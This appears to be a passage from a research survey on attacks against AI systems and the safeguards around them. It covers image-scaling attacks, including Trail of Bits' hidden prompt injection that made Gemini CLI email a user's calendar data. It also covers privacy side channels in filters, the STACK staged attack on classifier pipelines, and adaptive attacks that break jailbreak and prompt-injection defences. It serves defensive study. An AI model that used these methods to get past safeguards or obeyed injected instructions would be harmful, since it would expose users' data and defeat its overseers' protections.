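A network can also be vulnerable when an attacker combines two changes that its developer considered separately. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker divide one budget between a rotation or shift and L∞ noise. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of the network trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0%. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) thought that dividing the budget restricted the attacker unreasonably. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, they allowed the full amount of both changes, because people can't tell a rotated image from the same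 rotated image with faint noise added.

Rowe and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on images altered by noise or by a rotation or shift, whichever was worse for each image. It got 49.9% right when the attacker could use either type of change and 14.3% when the attacker used both together. Training that alternated at random between noise, rotations or shifts, and the combination raised the second figure to 35.3%. Training only on the combination achieved 25.8% at best against the combined attack.

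These experiments show that hardening an image network against one change can leave it vulnerable to another, or make it more vulnerable than before. They are several years old and used small images or a reduced set of categories, so their percentages don't indicate how well current image systems would perform.

### Hardened Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Go seems a more favourable place to build a robust system, because an attacker can act only through legal moves and the best programs play far better than people. Two players place stones on a board and capture groups by surrounding them. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo until the adversary learned the *cyclic attack*, which lures KataGo into forming a ring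 of stones and then captures the ring.

The adversary won 97% of its games against one version of KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat it. People can understand its trick and teach beginners to avoid it, so it seemed that a strong program could learn to handle it too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one. They assumed that the attacker could run the program's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

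KataGo's developer had already adopted the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games began from positions that showed the cyclic attack. The hardened program stopped losing to the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, the adversary won 47% of 400 games. Tseng and colleagues also beat later versions of KataGo, which had more than twice as much of this training.

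The second defence took nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suspected that local processing made large rings hard to judge.

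In the table, *visits* measure how much the program searches before each move. The December 2023 version of KataGo plays above human level with only 64 visits.

| Defence | What the new attack did | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 version | Induced KataGo to give away two stones, without using a ring | 91% at 512 visits |
| Same defence, May 2024 version | Used a larger, oblong ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
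| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Kept a very small group inside the ring | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Same defence, adversary trained separately | Used a long ring and left many stones one move from capture | 81% at 512 visits |
| Vision transformer | Made small groups inside the ring on a crowded board | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The attack without a ring relied on a rule against repeating earlier board positions. KataGo gave away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the rule prohibited that capture, so a dead group of the adversary's stones came back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received information about which moves the rule prohibited.

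All the other attacks in the table used rings. To a person, these rings look similar and are about equally easy to defend against. The network had learned to handle the rings it trained on, but not rings in general. A developer could therefore list "cyclic attacks" in a threat model, train on thousands of examples, and still wrongly believe the network was robust to them.

The defences did increase the computing power that attacks required. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits levelled off at a win rate of 4% at 4,096 visits, but it had used less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and suggested that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The difficulty was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing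 power as the defensive training over the nine rounds.

A later network, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025), mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original cyclic attack, the paper's measure of the attack's probability was 23.9% for this network, compared with 70.4% for a purely convolutional one. Those games already existed, so the result is comparable to KataGo's early success against the original adversary and doesn't show how the new network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

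### Recent results and partial transfer

Tseng and colleagues also thought it promising to train a program against a population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of this idea in the fighting game Street Fighter, with agents from several such methods, including league training, in which an agent practises against a changing pool of rivals. A new opponent trained only to beat the league agent won about 94% of the time. This result is discouraging, but Street Fighter is very different from Go, so it doesn't rule out the approach for KataGo.

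Settings that make an attack strong against one defence don't reliably make it strong against another, which makes defences hard to compare. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment with six defences for agents that learn by trial and error. The experimenters ran 432 versions of one attack against each defence, varying only the attack's training settings. The strongest 5% of versions against each defence overlapped little. A tester who tuned the attack against one defence and reused it on the others would probably have overestimated how robust the others were.

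Recent work on language models gives more support to the idea that robustness can transfer. *CHASE* (2026) describes three rounds in which one model learned to write jailbreaks and another learned to resist them. On five held-out attacks, the average harm score of the defender's replies was 43% lower than the original model's after the first round and 76% lower after the third. The attacking model found a way past the defender in 51% of cases in the first round and 76% by the third, which on its own would make the defender look worse. But the harm score of the replies it obtained fell by about half.

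Hardening against one attack can also help against others. In the image experiments, for example, L1 training helped against L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. How much it helps depends on the model and the pair of attacks, so a developer can only find out by testing the model against both.

Another objection is that it's unfair to criticise a defence for failing against attacks it never claimed to stop. Some researchers had called an earlier L∞-trained MNIST model overfitted because it failed against L1 and L2 changes. Tramèr and Boneh thought this somewhat unfair, since the model did what its builders had trained it to do. Testers also need a stated threat model to measure robustness, but that doesn't help a firm whose attackers can use changes outside it.

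### From one model to a complete system

These experiments isolate a single model, which makes the cause of a failure easier to find but leaves out much of what matters in a product. Tseng and colleagues' adversaries could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as the experimenters' budget allowed. A company might limit requests to its assistant, or the developer might update it after the first successful attack. Tseng and colleagues suggested defences that adapt during an attack but didn't test them, so the adversaries' win rates don't predict how often an attacker would succeed against a system with such defences.

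A real system may also be weaker than its hardened model, because an attacker can use channels that the experiment left out. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example involving software agents that share an environment. A defence called CAMP, which protects an agent against attackers who manipulate its environment, made no difference when the attack came from the behaviour of other agents.

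Tramèr and Boneh warned that combining two classifiers, each robust to a different type of change, may produce a system that is robust to neither. Suppose one classifier resists L∞ changes and the other resists L1 changes. An attack of either type can fool the classifier that doesn't resist it, so the two give different answers, and the software that combines the answers may have no way to determine which is right.

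## Experiments on the components around and beneath the model

Adversarial training hardens only the model, but ordinary software usually resizes, crops or compresses a picture before it reaches the model. An attacker who controls the output of that software doesn't need to fool the model.

### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Many image classifiers accept only one size of picture, often 224 by 224 pixels, so software has to shrink larger pictures first. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 this way keeps about 50,000 of roughly a million pixels, or 5%. Bilinear and bicubic scaling average nearby pixels using weights, but many original pixels can still have little or no effect on the result.

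An *image-scaling attack* alters the pixels that software keeps when it shrinks a picture for the model. The attacker picks a harmless picture and a target picture, then finds the smallest change to the harmless one that makes it shrink into the target. If the software keeps one pixel in sixteen, the attacker can alter that one and leave the other fifteen alone. A person viewing the full-size picture sees the harmless image with faint noise, while the model receives the target.

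Xiao, Chen and colleagues introduced the image-scaling attack in *Seeing is not believing* (2019). Quiring, Müller and Rieck explain in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) that the attacker needs to know the scaling method and the model's input size, but not the model's weights or training data. Software libraries offer few scaling methods, and Xiao and colleagues showed that an attacker can work out which one a system uses by sending it queries. The attack would succeed even against a classifier that resisted every adversarial example, because after scaling the classifier receives a clean picture of the attacker's chosen target and labels it correctly.

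In *Adversarial preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues traced image-scaling attacks to the unequal weighting of pixels and proposed two ways to prevent them. One is area scaling, which weights every pixel equally, so an attacker would have to change the picture visibly. The other reconstructs the most heavily weighted pixels from their neighbours. Area scaling is slower than the vulnerable methods, and a firm that buys a closed product may be unable to change how the product scales images.

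These defences protect the scaling step, but an attacker can target the scaler and the model together. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) designed such an attack in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* and found that most existing scaling defences were ineffective against it. The combined attack is presumably easier, since the shrunken picture only has to differ enough to fool the classifier, rather than become a completely new picture.

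Image-scaling attacks can also hide tampering with training data. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, planted a backdoor in a classifier of small photographs by adding a black square to some training pictures and giving them a label they chose. When they altered 5% of the training pictures, the classifier gave that label to almost every test picture with the square. Hiding the square with a scaling attack didn't reduce the success rate, and it made the square hard to notice in a quick check of the full-size pictures.

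Quiring and Rieck then tried two detectors that Xiao and colleagues had proposed. Both shrink a picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. The detectors missed the backdoors because the square was too small to change the overall comparison much.

Quiring and colleagues later developed better detectors. Some look for the regular pattern that evenly spaced alterations leave in a picture's frequency spectrum, while others compare the pixels directly. When an attack replaced the whole picture, both types detected at least 99% of cases. When it changed only a small area, the frequency detectors caught 90% and the pixel detectors at least 75%. The frequency detectors failed against attackers who adapted to them, but the pixel detectors still worked. The researchers therefore recommend using both.

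### Hidden instructions in production assistants

Newer models accept pictures of many sizes, but the products around them may still shrink large uploads. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security company used this shrinking to deliver prompt injections. The hidden instructions became readable only after the product shrank the picture.

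In the main demonstration, a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The assistant read instructions hidden in the picture and used Zapier, a service that connects applications, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. Trail of Bits had set up Zapier with its default configuration, which approved every tool call without asking the user.

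The attack passed from the picture through the scaling software, the model and the tool gate to the outgoing email. The model's training didn't stop it, and the gate had no rule to enforce. A confirmation request would at least have given the user a chance to notice an unexpected email.

Trail of Bits also got the attack to work on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an assistant from another company. Libraries implement the same scaling method in slightly different ways, so the testers first uploaded test patterns to each product and examined the distortions to identify the exact software it used. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture rather than the smaller one the model received, so even a careful user would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

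Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploaded pictures instead of shrinking them. If a product must shrink pictures, it should show users exactly what the model will receive. The company considers it more important to prevent text in a picture from triggering a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit approval, since this also helps against prompt injections that arrive by other channels. It considers picking the least vulnerable scaling method unreliable because attackers aren't limited to the methods the company tested.

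### Attacks that allow for the preprocessor

Preprocessing can also make a system look safer than it is. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the label a system gives a picture and keeps altering the picture until the label changes. Researchers had mostly tested these attacks on models alone. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, put common preprocessors in front of an image classifier and found that the attacks became much weaker.

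The preprocessor removes some of the attacker's changes. If an attacker alters only pixels that the preprocessor discards, the label can't change and the query is wasted. For cropping and resizing, Sitawarin and colleagues avoided this by searching at the model's input size and then calculating the smallest matching change to the full-size picture. For compression, they concentrated the search on changes likely to survive it.

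The table gives the average size, in L2 distance, of the change one of the tested attacks needed to fool the classifier. A smaller distance means a stronger attack.

| Preprocessor | Attack that ignores it | Attack that allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | Not applicable |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour scaling, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear scaling, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
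| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Bilinear scaling made the ordinary attack seven times weaker, but nearly all of this protection disappeared when the attacker accounted for the scaling. With JPEG compression, the informed attack needed a smaller change than it did against the bare model, so the compression may have made the system easier to fool. The neural compressor kept much more of its protective effect. Combining preprocessors also reduced the informed attacker's advantage. When the attacker had to produce a specific wrong label, which is harder, accounting for nearest-neighbour scaling reduced the necessary change by a factor of 4.7. Accounting for scaling, cropping and JPEG compression together reduced it by a factor of only 1.8.

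An attacker first has to find out what preprocessing a system does. Sitawarin and colleagues guessed the preprocessing, altered test pictures in ways that it would erase if the guess was right, and checked whether the labels stayed the same. They tried this on public models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Identifying a common resizing setting took about 49 queries on average, cropping took 52 and JPEG compression 70. When they assumed that the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels, identifying the resizing took 632 queries. The attacker has to do this only once per system.

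The same problem affects attacks prepared on one model and used on another. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that many earlier experiments left out the target's normal preprocessing, and that including it weakened the attacks. A defender who tests only with such attacks might attribute resistance to the model when it came from an image resizer.

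### How a system splits text

Language models have a preprocessor of their own, the *tokeniser*, which splits text into tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. If a guard classifier and the model it protects use different tokenisers, they receive the same message as different sequences of tokens. An unusual spelling might then break up a word that the guard relies on while leaving the message clear to the model. The guard is then like the person in the scaling attack who looks at the full-size picture. A developer can reduce this risk by giving both the same tokeniser, but the added similarity may make them more likely to miss the same attacks.

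Some developers keep their tokenisers secret, but this gives limited protection. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) recovered the entire list of tokens used by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by asking it questions. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so the researchers put a fact at the start of a message, added filler text, and then asked about the fact. If the model couldn't answer, the filler had taken up enough tokens to push the fact out of range. Repeating this with different fillers revealed which strings counted as one token.

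Developers build a tokeniser's token list from a large sample of text, so the list can contain rare strings from that sample. GPT-2's list includes the usernames of people who posted often on Reddit. This did little harm because the posts were public, but a tokeniser built from medical records could expose more sensitive information. Knowing how a system splits a phrase into tokens may also help an attacker write inputs that the system processes incorrectly.

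### Privacy defences that leak

Debenedetti and colleagues use the term *privacy side channel* when a component around a model reveals much more about its training data or users' queries than the model alone would. They found such leaks in four types of component.

| Component | Purpose | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training data filter | Removes duplicates or suspicious records before training | Whether a given record was in the collected data |
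| Input preprocessor | Splits text into tokens and cuts off what doesn't fit | The token list, including rare strings |
| Output filter | Blocks replies that copy the training data | Whether a given text was in the training data |
| Query filter | Blocks queries that resemble earlier ones | Whether another user sent a given query |

Three of the four components in the table can serve as defences. *Deduplication*, for example, removes repeated records from training data because models are more likely to memorise a record that appears many times. Suppose a hospital is training a classifier on medical scans, and an attacker who has a copy of one patient's scan wants to know whether the hospital's data includes it. Learning that it does could reveal that the patient had a certain disease.

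To find out whether a patient's scan is in the data collected to train a hospital's model, an attacker adds a copy of the scan with a wrong label. The hospital's software then removes every picture that occurs more than once. If the patient's scan was in the data, the software deletes both it and the attacker's copy. Otherwise the copy stays, and the model learns its wrong label. After training, the attacker submits the scan and checks how strongly the model favours that label. If the model has not learned the wrong label, the patient's scan was probably in the collected data.

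Debenedetti and colleagues tested this attack on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in the robustness experiments. The attack identified 98% of the pictures that had been in the data, while wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 of those that had not. Without deduplication, the best earlier attack identified 4% with one planted picture and 6.3% with eight.

Some software keeps one copy of each duplicate, so the attacker's copy survives about half the time. Against such software, the attack identified only 41% of the pictures. But many filters also remove near-duplicates, which the attacker can exploit. If the software treats two pictures as duplicates when their similarity score is at least 0.9, the attacker can make several pictures that each score 0.9 against the target but only 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) against one another. If the target is absent, the planted pictures are too different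 to count as duplicates, and most of them stay. If the target is present, it matches all of them, so the software groups them together and keeps only one picture. Eight planted pictures raised the identification rate to 90%, and the attack still worked when the attacker's guess at the threshold was off by 2%.

Other defences that compare training records have the same weakness. In federated learning, many users train a shared model on their own devices and send in updates. The FoolsGold defence reduces the influence of users whose updates look alike, because they may be one attacker with several accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues added a user whose data resembled a target's. If the model failed to learn from this user, the target was probably taking part. Guesses made this way were right 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a strong attack that didn't use the side channel.

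### A privacy guarantee that stops at the filter

Deduplication can also undermine *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any single record can affect a trained model. Apart from a small allowance, adding or removing one record may change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means better privacy. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each record's influence during training and adding random noise.

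The guarantee of differential privacy covers the data that the training program receives. Debenedetti and colleagues added 256 near-duplicates of one picture to a dataset, deduplicated it and then trained with differential privacy. Because that picture's presence determined which near-duplicates remained after deduplication, adding or removing it changed 256 training examples. The researchers ran the attack on 128 models to estimate the real privacy loss.

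| ε according to the training program | Measured minimum for the whole system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

An ε of 1 allows the odds to change by a factor of about 2.7, and an ε of 7.5 by about 1,800. The proof and the program were both correct, but the calculation started after the deduplication filter, when the target had already affected the data. A correct figure for the whole system would have to include the filter's effect.

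Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication. Privacy loss under differential privacy grows exponentially with the number of copies of a record, and ordinary models memorise repeated text. A developer who stopped removing duplicates would avoid an attack that requires planted data but expose much more private information to simpler attacks.

### Filters that reveal what they block

A *memorisation filter* stops a language model from copying its training data. Before the system shows each new token, the filter checks whether the last few tokens match a sequence in that data, and if so, it substitutes another token. So any sequence the system produces can't have been in the training data. An attacker can also test whether a sequence was in the data by setting up a conversation in which that sequence is the obvious continuation. If the system doesn't write it, the filter has probably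 blocked it.

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, had such a filter. Debenedetti and colleagues tested it on several years of changes to a popular public program. With the filter on, Copilot could always produce the new code from changes made after October 2021, so that code wasn't in its training data. They concluded that GitHub had probably finished collecting the data that month, which matched the known date for other OpenAI models of the time. Copilot's filter appeared to use approximate matching, and the test wrongly marked some older changes as absent from the training data, but the shift in October was clear.

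Their next experiment attacked a simulated product rather than a real one. They built a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of public language models, and added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to its list of blocked text. Starting from the standard header that begins every such key, the attack tested possible next tokens and kept those that the filter blocked. It recovered about 90% of the keys, at almost the same rate for models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The models had never trained on the keys, so all the leaked information came from the filter.

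To recognise private text, a filter has to compare outputs with that text or with something derived from it. Users who can see the result can use it to test guesses about the text. A more accurate filter makes this worse, because a block is then stronger evidence that the guess was right. Training the model with differential privacy doesn't help, because the filter uses the original data.

Query filters can also reveal one user's queries to another. An attacker searching for an adversarial example often sends many slightly different pictures. Some defences record a fingerprint of every query and block any new query that closely resembles an earlier one. They compare queries across all accounts, so that an attacker can't avoid detection by opening several. Debenedetti and colleagues sent 1,000 pictures through such a system to represent other users' queries, then submitted those pictures again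 along with 1,000 new ones. The filter blocked all the old pictures and none of the new ones.

If the firm in the earlier example put a filter like this on its assistant, an employee could upload a draft redundancy notice to find out whether a manager had already uploaded one. Comparing queries only within each account would prevent this leak, but an attacker could again use several accounts to evade the filter. The same trade-off arises when a product tells users which safeguard blocked a request, because the information helps both honest users and attackers.

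### Side effects of other defences

A wider survey, *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), suggests that defences often have unintended effects. It compared seven defences for classifiers with eight risks to security, privacy and fairness. Researchers had not yet explored 14 of the 56 combinations, and the survey assessed some of the others by analogy with other attacks.

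Many of the known effects were harmful. Adversarial training makes it easier to tell whether a record was in the training data and to reconstruct training records. It also widens the gap in accuracy between classes of input. Differential privacy protects training records, but in several experiments it made models easier to fool with adversarial examples. One experiment found that suitable training settings could avoid this. Removing unusual records protects against tampering with the data, but when a developer retrains a model without the records most exposed to privacy attacks, the model memorises other records and exposes those instead.

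Adding a defence does not always weaken the others, and some combinations can help. Removing unusual inputs also reduces the risk from adversarial examples, because these tend to look unusual too. Duddu and colleagues predicted that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct private inputs from its answers, and their experiments supported this.

Duddu and colleagues attribute these interactions to overfitting, in which a model does better on its training data than on new data, and to memorisation of individual records. This explanation fits effects inside a single model, but it can't explain the key extraction experiment, in which the model had memorised none of the keys. Their survey and Debenedetti and colleagues' work therefore describe separate sources of side effects, and a developer might reduce memorisation in the model but still leak the same data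 through a filter.

A developer can't use the survey to estimate how often a new defence will do harm. It covers published research on classifiers, mostly from leading conferences, and researchers may be more likely to study and publish harmful interactions than harmless ones.

### Hardware, network traffic and shared caches

Components beneath the model can also leak information. Debenedetti and colleagues list earlier experiments that recovered a model's design or weights from a chip's power use, electromagnetic signals, timing or memory access patterns. Others did so by causing hardware faults, and at least one experiment reconstructed a user's query from power measurements. Most of these attacks need physical access or very precise measurements, whereas attacks on privacy filters need only ordinary access to a system's answers.

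Cloud computing can make precise measurements easier, because an attacker may be able to rent hardware that other customers also use. Programs that share a chip can affect each other's timing through its caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. A provider can prevent this by giving each customer a separate chip, at a higher price.

Hardware faults also threaten a model's defences. Refusal training exists only as numbers in memory, so an attacker who could change the right ones might weaken it without sending the model any input. Error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs isolated changes, makes this harder but uses some capacity and can reduce speed.

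An attacker watching the network may be able to guess the topic of an encrypted conversation without access to the machine. Encryption hides the content of a message, but not its approximate size or when it was sent. Many assistants send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it, so the attacker can see a sequence of sizes and delays, and some topics may produce distinctive sequences. To make guessing harder, the provider can pad the pieces to a standard size, which uses more bandwidth, or send several at once, which makes the reply appear less smoothly.

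Serving software can also leak information through its caches. If many messages begin with the same text, the software may save its work on that text and reuse it, so later messages with the same opening get a faster response. If all customers share the saved work, an attacker with an ordinary account could time the responses to test whether someone else had recently sent a particular opening. Debenedetti and colleagues point to a similar weakness in cloud storage services that keep only one copy of identical files. Giving each customer a separate cache would stop the leak between customers but would save less computing time.

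### What the attacks cost

The attacks on surrounding components vary enormously in the number of queries they need. Checking whether someone else had sent a picture took one query. Recovering one private key from the simulated filter took about 340,000, which would take about four days at one query a second, or more than nine years for an employee limited to 100 messages a day. Recovering GPT-2's full token list took about 820 million queries, or 26 years at one a second, although finding out how the model split a particular text into tokens took only about 30,000 queries per megabyte.

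Getting access is often harder for an attacker than making enough queries. The deduplication attack requires a copy of the target record and a way to add data to the training set before the developer removes duplicates. This is plausible when a developer collects pictures from the public web, but much harder when a hospital uses only its own scans. The attacker learns only whether the record was in the data, so few people would have a reason to try.

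None of these experiments measured how often attackers use such methods. Debenedetti and colleagues used public data or their own systems to avoid harming anyone. They knew of only one widely deployed filter that checked outputs against an entire training set, which was Copilot's. Trail of Bits demonstrated its attack on real products but gave no success rates and reported no cases of criminal use. Few known cases would be weak evidence of safety, because the victim of an image-scaling attack sees only an ordinary picture.

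Query limits are the obvious response to attacks that need many queries, and they would make key extraction impractical for most people. They would do little against an image-scaling attack, because an attacker who knows how a product shrinks pictures needs the victim to upload only one.

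## Experiments that attack layered safeguards on language models

The firm's assistant checks typed requests with an input classifier, uses a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and checks replies with an output classifier. Anthropic and OpenAI protect their most capable models in roughly this way, mainly to stop people from getting help with weapons. Testing how well these safeguards work together requires attacking all of them at once, which few researchers had done until 2025. Researchers had mostly tested a model or a classifier on its own.

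### A pipeline built for testing

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built a complete safeguard pipeline and then attacked it. Most of them work at FAR.AI, a research organisation, or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The pipeline protected Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, with one classifier that checked requests and another that checked replies. The output classifier received only the reply, because text in the request that defeated the input classifier might have defeated it too.

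A classifier with a lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless queries, so a comparison is fair only if the classifiers block harmless queries equally often. The researchers set the thresholds so that each pipeline refused 15% of harmless queries. That rate is far too high for most products, so the test favoured the defender.

The experiments used two sets of harmful questions. StrongREJECT has 313 questions on subjects such as violence, illegal goods and disinformation, and some of the questions could have innocent uses. ClearHarm has only questions about weapons, and answering any of them would mean giving dangerous information. Another model graded the replies, and an attack counted as a success only if the reply got full marks for being both specific and convincing.

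The researchers first tried three existing attacks. The most effective overall was Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP), which rewrites a question using persuasion techniques. PAP made 40 attempts at each question and was counted as successful if at least one worked. The table shows the percentage of questions on which PAP succeeded.

| Classifier on both sides of the model | StrongREJECT | ClearHarm |
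|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 99 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57 | 84 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47 | 77 |
| WildGuard | 41 | 64 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3, with instructions | 33 | 1 |
| Gemma 2, with instructions | 12 | 0 |

Developers trained the first four classifiers to recognise harmful text. The last two are ordinary chat models, which the researchers prompted with instructions and a few examples to answer yes or no. Gemma 2 did best, even though ShieldGemma is a version of the same model with extra training for this task. Neither of the other existing attacks got past the Gemma 2 pipeline on either set of questions. A developer who stopped testing here would have measured an attack success rate of 0% on the most dangerous questions.

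### Defeating the layers one at a time

PAP got answers to 99% of the ClearHarm questions from the bare model, so the classifiers caused the 0% result. But PAP's designers hadn't meant it to get past classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues therefore built a staged attack, also called STACK. It uses PAP against the model and runs a separate automated search for text that makes each classifier accept what it should block. The attacker then combines the results in one message.

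The search has to go from front to back, because the attacker learns nothing about the later layers from a request that the input classifier blocks. The attacker also has to know which layer blocked each request. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate texts for each of three layers, and exactly one works against each layer. If the attacker learns only that a message failed, finding the right combination could take a billion attempts. An attacker who also learns which layer blocked it can solve the layers in turn, in at most 3,000 attempts, because the attempts add up across the layers instead of multiplying.

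McKenzie and colleagues assumed that the attacker had this information but couldn't see the classifiers' scores or weights. Their best attack succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm questions. The text that misled the classifiers also distracted the model, so the staged attack got fewer answers from the bare model than PAP did. Adding the classifiers reduced its success rate only slightly further. Most of the difference between 99% and 71% therefore came from this distraction, which they suggest a later version could reduce.

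The search took 507 hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and renting them for that time cost about $1,000. The output classifier accounted for 436 of those hours, because the model had to write a reply for every attempt. These figures exclude the considerable cost of finding good settings for the attack. The researchers repeated the experiment with three other models in place of Qwen3-14B, and also on StrongREJECT, and the attack's success rate was above 30% in every case.

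### An attack prepared on a substitute

Even if a developer hides which component blocked a request, an attacker may be able to prepare the attack on a different system. McKenzie and colleagues built a substitute pipeline with classifiers that were based on Qwen3 and had much simpler instructions. They could see these classifiers' scores, which they used to search for misleading text, and they then used that text against the Gemma 2 pipeline. The attack succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm questions. It took 15 hours of computing, which cost about $30, and sent the target only 40 attempts per question, which a company monitoring its traffic would be less likely to notice.

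An attacker with no feedback at all might succeed less than 33% of the time. To save time, the researchers chose the most promising texts by testing them on the target's individual classifiers. They think an attacker could make the same choice by testing combinations on the whole pipeline, but they didn't try it. The output classifier in the experiment judged only finished replies. The attack would have failed against one that checks a reply while the model is still writing it, as many products do to avoid delays.

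In a shorter account, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), the same researchers list further limits. Their models were probably much smaller than those in commercial products, and they hadn't trained their classifiers on large amounts of specially generated data, as Anthropic does. All the questions were in English, and those in the main test were about weapons. The 71% therefore applies only to one experimental pipeline, and a commercial pipeline could be stronger or weaker.

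The researchers mainly recommend making every refusal look the same. The protected model can also write the refusals when a classifier blocks a request. A blocked request can continue through the remaining stages so that the response time doesn't reveal which stage blocked it, though the company then pays to process requests that it will refuse anyway. Attacks prepared on a substitute are harder to prevent. The researchers advise companies to keep their classifiers and any closely related models private, and to train them on private data so that they differ from anything an attacker can download.

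### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested their defences on fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that used little computing power. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and used much more computing power.

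The researchers chose from four methods, using the ones they thought most likely to work. The first uses the model's gradients to select words, as in the attacks on image classifiers. The second trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for getting closer to success. In the third, a model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts using feedback from a critic. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

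| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden test for injected instructions | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
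| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list, and Meta SecAlign had let through 2%. The defences that train a model on attacks failed for much the same reason as the hardened Go programs, which had learned to handle little beyond the examples they trained on. Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training made image classifiers robust only when the training program kept searching for new attacks.

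The contestants beat every defence they faced. On a selection of the same tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants, as a group, 100%. This compares one program with several hundred people, so it doesn't show that a typical person would do better than the program. But it suggests that a developer who tests only with automated attacks will miss some attacks that people can find.

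Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could break each defence, but did not try to measure how hard it would be. Their search program received the filters' confidence scores, which a product would probably hide. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The evidence on stacked defences is thinner, because the researchers mainly tested each defence separately. However, they say that their attacks succeeded even against several filters combined, and that adding more filters doesn't solve the problem. They still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because filters stop some unsophisticated attackers.

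### Judging the request and the reply together

Most of the filters in those tests were small classifiers trained on known attacks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which weren't among the 12, use larger models. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of what the classifiers should allow and block. The first version, from 2025, had an input classifier and an output classifier. It added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

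*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that Anthropic found in this version. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a long, harmless text and had the model piece it together. Others got the model to disguise its reply, sometimes so well that no one could understand it without seeing the request.

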